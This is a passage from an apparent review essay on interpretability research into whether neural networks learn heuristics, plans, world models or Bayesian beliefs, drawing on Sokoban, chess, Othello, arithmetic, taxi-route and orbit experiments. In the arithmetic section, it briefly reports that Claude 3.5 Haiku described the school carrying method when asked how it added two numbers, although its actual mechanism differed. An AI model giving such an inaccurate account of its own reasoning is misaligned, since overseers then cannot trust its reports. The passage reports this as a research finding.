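A mouse with fewer than 16 visits per place does better if it ignores the differences between places than if it estimates each place separately. More memory or faster computation would not help, because the separate estimates mostly reflect chance.

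Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2018 that heuristics amount to Bayesian inference with extreme priors. For example, under Bayes' rule, a learner already certain that all the feeding places are alike would use only the overall average, while a learner with no expectations about their similarity would estimate each place separately. Combining the two estimates corresponds to the correct prior and does better than either alone in every row.

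On this view, ignoring information is a crude substitute for giving it the right weight. Gigerenzer's view still has merit, because the mouse can choose the right weight only if it knows how much places usually differ. Without that knowledge, it may do better with the crude rule when data are scarce. A learner can therefore use a heuristic that works well, and even approximates Bayesian inference, without having a detailed model.

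### Plans in an agent trained without a model

Researchers can look inside trained networks to see whether learning produces planning or only collections of rules. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards over 250 million steps, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. However, its design suited the task, because its internal activity forms a grid that matches the board and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

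Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find plans, they trained linear classifiers to predict from the network's activity at each square whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These did far better than classifiers given only the board. The decoded directions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before starting, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

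The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes mainly from examples in which a direct but blocked route appears and a longer one then replaces it.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's activity to represent the long one. When they edited the final layer, the network walked the longer path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. For pushing a box along the longer route, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

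Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans of a similar network to its weights. Of its 96 internal channels, 59 mark squares from which a box or the agent will later move, mostly with a separate channel for each direction. The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time in the appropriate direction, so they encode part of the game's transition function. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

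The network's success rate fell by 57.6% when the researchers repeatedly wiped what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, and by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37. The network had trained on ten-by-ten boards, but when the researchers strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level, where a table of memorised positions would have been useless.

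This planner relies on a heuristic of its own instead of calculating how long each route is. Routes grow a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects first and suppresses its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

The Sokoban results show that rewards alone can produce planning and part of a model. But Sokoban has no chance or hidden information, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

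### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a search program with a neural network that suggests moves. The network learns to predict which moves the search will examine most, so its suggestions are stored results of earlier search. It might make these predictions entirely by recognising patterns on the board.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. They then replaced the stronger network's activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered board. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the network's next turn after the first.

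In one middle layer, replacing the network's activity at the square where a piece would land on the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing the activity at the most sensitive of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. A simple classifier could also identify the third move's landing square from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

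Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that it considers several and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varied greatly from position to position. Jenner and colleagues also chose puzzles that are hard to solve by pattern recognition alone, so their results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

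Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the network's top move after each layer. Among puzzles that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, they found 8,648 in which the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these failures. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

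Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so giving the threats more weight sometimes helps.

The preference for safety resembles Ruthenis's heavy proxy rule. Safe play usually goes with winning, but here it overrides a calculation that would win. The training target does not favor caution in these positions, since on average 93.1% of the search would have gone to the correct move. However, the experiments examined a finished network, so they do not show whether the preference formed before look-ahead and then blocked it, as Ruthenis's argument would require.

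### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Addition has a short, general procedure, so a learner under pressure to be compact might be expected to find it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four language models instead used what they call a "bag of heuristics". (Other researchers have reported similar collections of rules in a network that plays Othello.)

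For the problem 226 − 68, one artificial neuron in the model Llama 3 8B responded because the answer lay between 150 and 180. If another favoured answers that end in 8, and a third favoured answers between 140 and 165, only 158 would satisfy all three. Each neuron adds a little to the score of the answers it favours, without strictly ruling out the others, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

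For each arithmetic operation, 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers, about 1.5% of the layer's total, accounted for most of the model's performance on that operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

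In another model, Pythia-6.9B, these rules were the main source of correct answers at every stage of training the researchers examined. They found no sign of a general procedure that came before the rules or replaced them. One limitation is that the models read a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder to learn. Another is that the researchers chose the categories of rule themselves.

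In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of labour in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

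The "6 plus 9" rule was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The language model predicted the volume's year of publication by combining the volume number with the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the rule with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The founding year did not appear in the text, so the rule's condition depended on something the language model supplied from its own knowledge. Ruthenis expects this kind of rule to develop once a learner has a model of the world.

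Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for this kind of reuse in three Llama models. They found a compact set of neurons that the models used for plain sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already forming, so the repairs show that the formats share these neurons, but not what went wrong earlier.

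The same network can use partial rules for one task and plan for another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found such plans in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

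### Rules that read from a model and rules that replace one

Suppose a mouse usually reaches its food through a north gate, and one evening it sees from a distance that the gate is shut. If its rule is "at this junction, turn north", it will keep turning north until repeated failures have weakened the rule. If its rule is "if the north gate is shut, turn south", it will turn south the first time it reaches the junction. A mouse that plans would also turn south at once, and could work out what to do if the south route were blocked too, even without a rule for that combination.

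Three kinds of test could distinguish these cases.

| Test | Rule that replaces a model | Rule that reads from a model | Search over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner observes a distant change but gets no new reward | It acts as before | It changes its action if a rule covers the change | It can find an action for a new combination of changes |
| A researcher edits an inferred variable but leaves the input alone | There is no such variable to edit | All the rules that use the variable respond | The predicted consequences change, and the choice follows |
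| The learner gets more time to compute | It gains nothing | It gains only if the model needs time to update | It can make better choices in hard cases |

Behaviour alone may not show whether a system plans with a model, since the chip with 50,000 stored answers could pass for a planner. Editing an internal variable is more informative. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not have produced this change, although they also found evidence of such a link in the model.

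Being able to decode a variable from a learner does not show that the learner uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier classifiers for Sokoban plans relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. Edits based on those classifiers redirected the agent's own movements in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels that carry the plan.

A learner may also use several methods for the same decision. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that finding heuristics does not rule out exact computation in the same language model. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's outputs generally come from coalitions of parallel mechanisms, some much more reliable than others. If so, editing one mechanism may not change the output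 because another takes over, so a negative result is only weak evidence that the learner has no world model.

A single rule can also be of both kinds. The "6 plus 9" rule reads from a model when it uses a journal's founding year, but it also replaces part of a general procedure for addition. A test therefore has to specify what the model is supposed to represent. Changing the founding year would show whether the rule reads from knowledge about the journal. Testing the network on much longer numbers would show whether its rules together form a general method of addition.

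## What trained networks represent about the world behind their data

A network that learns from lists of moves in a board game or turns along a route never observes the board or the streets. It might still represent them, since knowing the current position helps predict the next move. Or it might learn thousands of small regularities in the lists that together give good predictions without any board or map. Both kinds of network can predict familiar data equally well, so researchers use three further kinds of test to distinguish them.

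### Reading, editing and checking for consistency

A probe is a classifier trained to read a variable, such as the contents of a square on a game board, from a network's internal activity. If the probe works on new games, the activity contains information about that square. But the activity also contains information about the moves so far, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a powerful probe might compute the board from those moves itself. A working probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu could read the board from a single-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to make predictions.

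An intervention test changes a network's internal activity until the probe decodes a different state, then checks whether the network's output fits that state. If it does, the network uses the information that the probe decodes. Replacing the representation of "Texas" with that of "California" inside a language model was one such test. These tests usually change one variable at a time, so success does not show that the network combines all the variables into a single model of the world.

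A consistency test uses only a network's outputs. If two taxi routes end at the same crossing, any turn that is legal after one is legal after the other, much as two histories in the same causal state have the same possible futures. If a network accepts a turn after one route and rejects it after the other, its outputs do not fit a single street map. The test covers the whole system, so a failure does not show which part is at fault.

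### A board behind a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, and a disc may change colour several times.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, with no rules or picture of the board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of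 all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, while a slightly more complex, nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network probably didn't come from the probe alone.

The researchers then edited the activity to change the colour of one disc, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that a look-up table is an implausible explanation, because it would have no entries for such boards.

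### Whose disc, not which colour

The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%.

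A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose the activity contains a number m, which is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and a number t, which is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum,

a × m + b × t + c.

The probe's scores for the two cases in which the disc is black are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which average c. Its scores for the two cases in which the disc is white are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also average c. Because the averages are equal, no choice of weights lets the probe score both black cases above both white ones, although it can read m directly.

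This result strengthened the evidence that the network represents the board, because a linear probe has little capacity to compute the board itself. Editing the representation also became simpler, since Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity, with an average of 0.10 errors.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of the board could be guessed without working out which discs had changed colour. A classifier that knew who had placed each disc, and how long ago, got 80% of the squares right. The linear black-or-white probe scored 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks captures. Garg's nonlinear probe scored 89%, which closes less than half of the gap between 80% and 100%. When discs were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's, the guess was right 81% of the time and the linear probe 99%, which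 closes 92% of the gap. The evidence that the network represents the board therefore comes mainly from these relative labels. A better way of guessing captures would raise the baseline and weaken this evidence somewhat.

### A compact board, computed by many local rules

A network can represent the board without having a compact procedure for updating it. A person can update an Othello position after each move by applying the same capture rule to every part of the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer per move to do the same, up to 60 in total, and Othello-GPT has eight.

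In 2024, researchers traced the network's calculations and found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on square A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the opponent". The neuron does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also misfires in some positions, and later layers correct the result. The researchers thought the network had only a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out that it also had a general method.

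Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting each neuron with a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer reasonably well. They then switched off the neurons that detect one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8% where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the output, but in most positions other mechanisms stopped the probability from falling that far. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested one set of rules for captures and found it wrong, which is mild evidence against a complete explanation in terms of simple rules.

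The network does not always need the full board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, it often predicted the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where they could read every square correctly. When few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

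"This disc is the opponent's" does well on the earlier tests for a concept, because it serves many predictions and researchers can change it separately. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network's activity which discs the latest move had captured. When they removed this signal for one captured disc, the network's predictions mostly fitted a board on which that disc had not changed colour, with an average of 0.49 errors against that board, compared with 1.69 without the edit. The network therefore represents the results of captures explicitly, even though it seems to compute them with many local rules. With about 25 million weights, it may have been under little pressure to use fewer rules.

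### One board for two games

A network can reuse its board representation across games with different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games. The games included one variant of Othello in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, and another in which trapped discs disappear. A probe trained on one game in a pair could edit the network's representation of the board in the second game almost as well as a probe trained on the second game, which suggests that the network did not keep a separate board for each.

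In a third variant, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the symbols for the squares. The representations of the two boards looked unrelated at first, but after the rotation that best aligned them, their similarity was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Random patterns aligned the same way scored 0.68. The network had learned the same layout of squares from both sets of symbols.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for traces of the rules themselves. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and detect whether a move used an occupied square, trapped no pieces or came out of turn. A simpler measure, based on how far the network's activity shifts between moves, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not edit the activity, so they have not shown that the network uses this information.

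A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games did poorly on consistency tests. Cao and colleagues recount that it would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems. Skilled players reach a narrower range of positions, but the championship network also trained on far fewer games, roughly 110,000 against 20 million, so the comparison does not show how much variety matters.

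### Maps from place names and taxi rides

Language models can acquire maps without any training in geography. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could read the coordinates of named places from Llama-2. Garg tested how well spelling alone predicts those coordinates, since a name such as "Iowa's Dallas County" contains an obvious clue. For places around the world, spelling accounted for 61% of the variation in coordinates, and a probe of the largest model accounted for 91%. For places in New York City, the figures were 33% and 36%, a difference within the margin of error. The probes are therefore evidence that Llama-2 contains a map of the world, but they are not good evidence that it contains a map of New York City.

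A network trained on taxi rides seemed at first to have no proper map of New York either. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate network had trained on random walks and chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was tangled and included streets that do not exist. Its routes also got much worse when the researchers kept forcing the taxi off course. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the true map.

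Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of the 4,516 intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, when the taxi was there. A linear probe also identified the next intersection for 89% of legal moves. When they edited the activity to represent the taxi as beside its destination, the network's next turn usually took it there.

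They traced the illegal turns to errors about the taxi's location. The network represents the intersections as overlapping patterns, mostly within 244 dimensions, just as two neurons can represent three concepts with some interference. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another may become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the current one. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these confusions still lead to legal turns.

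The test that produced the tangled map made such errors more likely. Half of its rides were at least 32 moves long, while training rides began nine moves from their destination. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of the test rides. This fell to 2.7% when the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true intersection.

They also re-examined the consistency test, using 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. 94 of the pairs failed because continuations that the network produced after one route were too improbable after the other. But in every pair, the researchers could read the correct intersection from the network's activity after both routes. The failures came later, on the difficult rides that the continuations created.

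This reply applies to one network trained on taxi rides, but not to all of them. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a network of the same size that had trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Only 17% of its intersections met the same standard, and it completed 0.2% of the rides with forced detours, while the network trained on random walks completed 63%. Random walks probably help because they show more of the turns available at each intersection. The training objective also mattered. In smaller networks, a probe could identify the next intersection for 82% of moves, and for 95% when training also required predicting the next internal state.

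### Orbits without Newton's law

A network may also track a state well but miss the law that governs how it changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted new orbits very accurately, even over long periods. But when they tested how it extrapolated to new problems, its answers depended only weakly on the quantities that Newton's laws use, such as the positions and velocities of the bodies. A network that had acquired Newtonian mechanics should have relied on those quantities. The law of gravitation they recovered from the network also changed with the part of the data they used.

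Vafa and colleagues compare this with the work of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses. His description predicted the orbits almost perfectly but did not explain them, and nobody could apply it to other kinds of motion.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) identifies three inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that the earlier network lacked: spatial smoothness, spatial stability and temporal locality. The network lacked spatial smoothness because it received positions as separate symbols and, before training, treated the symbols for neighbouring positions as unrelated. The researchers imposed temporal locality by limiting how much of the past the network could use.

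The effect of this limit is easiest to see from the two ways of predicting an orbit. If the sun's position is known, three points on a planet's path are enough to fix the ellipse, and a longer record makes the fit more reliable. Newton's method needs only the two latest positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The planet's acceleration follows from its current position relative to the sun. The network learned a model based on the shape of the orbit when it had a long record of the past, and one based on forces when the record was short.

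In this case a tighter limit on memory led to the more general, causal model, consistent with the claim about limited learners. However, the researchers chose the limit and the other preferences after identifying what had gone wrong. Their result shows that a transformer can learn Newton's law from orbits, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will usually lead to it. The experiments on taxis and orbits each used networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so neither shows what today's general-purpose AI systems cannot represent.

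### When a shared representation becomes worthwhile

Training on one narrow task does little to make a network recover the hidden state of the world. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* makes this argument mathematically by comparing a network that computes each answer directly from its input with one that first recovers the hidden variables and then computes the answer from them.

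All inputs and hidden variables are either −1 or +1, so one can write any function of them as a weighted sum of products. The function's degree is the largest number of variables in any of these products. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is

½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂,

which has degree 2. The theory uses degree as its measure of complexity and assumes that the learner prefers the simplest solution.

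For a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than recovering the hidden variables first. With several tasks, the learner can reuse the same hidden variables, and recovering them becomes the simpler option once the total reduction in degree across the tasks exceeds d², where d is the number of hidden variables. With four hidden variables and a reduction of two degrees per task, nine tasks are enough.

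A shared representation can still differ from the true variables. If every possible task is equally likely, all representations that preserve all the information do equally well on average. But if simple functions of the true variables are more common among the tasks than chance would predict, the simplest representation is the true one, apart from the order and signs of the variables. The theorem therefore depends on which tasks occur in the world, and it applies to the simplest solution, which training may not find.

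### Does tracking the world amount to understanding it?

Some philosophers and computer scientists see Othello-GPT as a step towards machine understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as good evidence that a network can update an internal representation as the situation changes. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and credits such a system with a hidden model of both the board and the rules. The evidence is stronger for a model of the board than for a model of the rules, since the network's methods for computing captures seem to be scattered among many neurons.

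Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, use case studies from the philosophy of science and mathematics to argue that even a perfect record of states and how they change could fall short of human understanding. For example, someone can verify that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it without grasping why the proof works. On this view, a model that correctly predicts each next state is like a person who only checks the lines.

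Several reviewers of the paper objected that it contains no experiments, and several that it never defines understanding. Gupta and Pruthi reply that philosophical arguments like theirs do not depend on experiments, and that philosophers have not agreed on a definition. One reviewer objected that they reach their conclusion by defining world models narrowly, and that a model that included abstract ideas, such as that of a prime number, might also contain what they say is missing. They answer that without some limit on what counts as part of a model, people could redescribe any success as a world model, and the idea would become untestable. Another reviewer pointed out that the AI system Gemini Deep Think solved five problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes more than checking other people's proofs.

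The objection does not directly threaten the claim that learners converge on compact causal models, because a learner could have such a model without understanding it in the human sense. But it identifies a weakness in tests that only check whether a network tracks the current state. A stronger test would check what the network predicts under changes that never occur in the training data. For example, if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law implies that a planet on a circular orbit would leave and never return. Kepler's ellipses can't be used to predict this, because they describe only the orbits that planets follow now.

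## Bayesian beliefs in trained networks

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so a network that tracks the board perfectly has no uncertainty to represent. In most environments, observations leave some uncertainty. A mouse that catches a smell on the left may have good reason to put the probability of food there at 80%, but it never observes that probability, only whether it finds food. Neural networks also usually learn from outcomes, such as the next word of a text, but training can still lead them to the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

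This could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence:

- **The outputs match a posterior.** The network predicts what someone who had applied Bayes' rule would predict. A printed table of the right answers would also pass this test.
- **The inner state encodes a posterior.** A researcher can read the probabilities of the hidden possibilities from the network's activity, including differences that do not affect its next prediction.
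- **The system updates by Bayes' rule.** When new evidence arrives, the network multiplies its old probabilities by how well each possibility predicted the evidence, then rescales them to add up to one.

### How a loss function produces a posterior

Suppose a box holds two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%. In each training episode, somebody picks a coin at random and flips it a few times, and the network predicts each flip without being told which coin it is. Its penalty for each flip is the logarithmic loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

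Take the third flip, after two heads. In 1,000 episodes, coin A comes up 500 times and starts with two heads in 320 of them. Coin B does so in 80 of its 500. The third flip is heads in 256 of the 320 episodes and 32 of the 80, which makes 288 out of 400. If the network gives heads a probability of p, its total loss over these episodes is

−288 log₂ p − 112 log₂(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 288/400 = 0.72.

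Bayes' rule gives the same number. After two heads, coin A is four times as likely as coin B, so the posterior is 80% for A and 20% for B, and the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Every other way of predicting has a higher loss.

| Method, after two heads | Probability of heads | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both coins, weighted by the posterior | 0.72 | 0.855 |
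| Assume the likelier coin | 0.80 | 0.882 |
| Ignore the first two flips | 0.60 | 0.901 |
| Copy the observed frequency | 1.00 | Infinite |

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the general result. If a task θ comes up in training with probability P(θ), the expected logarithmic loss is lowest for the prediction

P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past),

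where the sum runs over all the tasks. The loss depends only on the sequences, so the network has to match how often each sequence occurs across all tasks together. Those overall frequencies already contain the posterior, as the count of 288 out of 400 did. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the expected extra loss of any other predictor as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities for whole sequences are from the true ones. It is zero only if the two agree.

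The prior in this formula is the mix of tasks in training. If coin A had come up in 90% of the episodes, the best prediction after two heads would have been 79%. A network that memorises a small set of training tasks, as some did in the task-diversity experiments, can therefore be perfectly Bayesian and still fail on a new task, because its prior gives that task zero probability.

The result holds only if some setting of the network's weights produces the ideal predictions and training finds that setting. It also depends on how the training is set up. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified the training procedure and obtained agents that, unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, were sensitive to risk or acted differently in situations they knew little about. The derivation covers only the network's outputs, so finding out what happens inside a trained network requires experiments.

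### Trained networks and ideal agents

Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning because, by training on many short tasks, the network learns how to learn within a task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) points out that the trained network adapts to a new task through its activations, without changing its weights.

Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten flips from coins of unknown bias. An ideal predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, and its possible memories form a grid, with heads along one side and tails along the other. When the researchers plotted the network's activity in two dimensions, they saw a very similar grid. However, the loss gives a network no reason to store "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" in the same way, so its memory may hold more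 than the posterior. (Wentworth's theorem excludes this only by assuming the smallest sufficient memory.)

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on tasks whose ideal solution they could calculate: ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In the gambling tasks, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were practically indistinguishable from the ideal agent's, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

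The researchers then compared the two agents' internal states. They trained a small translator network to turn the recurrent network's state into the ideal agent's state, and found that the translated state led to the right output. Translation in the other direction often failed, probably because the recurrent network kept distinctions, such as the order of the flips, that the ideal agent had discarded.

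This is good evidence that the outputs match a posterior, but weaker evidence that the inner state encodes one. When the researchers compared only the states, untrained networks often did about as well as trained ones. A large random network tends to enter a different state after each history, so its state preserves the whole history, though in a disorderly form. A translator with three hidden layers can then do much of the counting itself.

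### Learning how much to trust a signal

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) found a better way to test for uncertainty inside a network. They trained simple networks on nine tasks from perception research and gave them only the correct answer after each trial.

In one task, the networks combined two noisy signals about the same quantity. Suppose smell suggests that food is two metres away and sound suggests four, and the smell is three times as reliable. The best estimate gives smell three quarters of the weight, which puts the food at 2.5 metres. The networks learned to do this because average squared error is lowest when the estimate is the mean of the posterior. People often combine signals in nearly the same way.

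The networks also handled combinations of reliability that were absent from their training data. Orhan and Ma trained one network on 50 examples in which both signals were equally reliable. When one signal was up to five times as strong as the other, the network correctly adjusted how it weighted them, and its error was only 10.9% above the ideal.

Combining an estimate of 2.5 metres from two signals with a third signal requires a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. If the third signal suggests 5.5 metres and is as reliable as the first two together, the best estimate moves to 4 metres. If it is ten times as reliable as the first two together, the best estimate moves to about 5.2 metres. Orhan and Ma froze the middle layer of a trained network, built it into a larger network with a third signal, and trained only the rest. The larger network performed close to the ideal, although all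 its information about the first two signals had to pass through the frozen layer. That layer must therefore have kept most of the information about the width of the posterior, even though its original task did not require it.

Networks of the same size with random middle layers did much worse, with errors more than double the ideal when they combined two signals. So training added something that a random encoding of the inputs lacks. The experiment supports the claim that the inner state encodes a posterior, or at least its centre and width, but it does not show that the networks compute the posterior by Bayes' rule.

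### The shape of a belief

Some posteriors have a shape so unusual that a network would be unlikely to reproduce it by accident. Suppose a cat sleeps in one of three rooms. Each night it has a 70% chance of staying in the same room and a 15% chance of moving to each of the others. A mouse cannot see the cat, but every night it hears a creak, a thud or a rattle. Each room has its own typical noise, which the mouse hears 60% of the time when the cat is there, and it hears each of the other two noises 20% of the time. This is a hidden Markov process, because the cat's next room depends only on its present one and the mouse never observes the room directly.

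At first each room has a probability of one third. After a creak, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. Before the next noise, the mouse should allow for the cat's having moved, which changes them to 48%, 26% and 26%. If it then hears a thud, it multiplies these by 20%, 60% and 20% and rescales the results, which gives 32%, 51% and 17%. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each room to each other room while making noise x, the new list is

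η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾).

Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with a corner for each room. The points for all possible sequences of noises form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated this fractal for a process of the same kind, then looked for it in a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol. They recorded 64 numbers from its final layer after each sequence and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of these numbers that best matched the calculated points. The fractal appeared in that projection. It emerged gradually during training and was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the sequences and plotted the other 80%. When they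 shuffled which point belonged to which sequence, the plotted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

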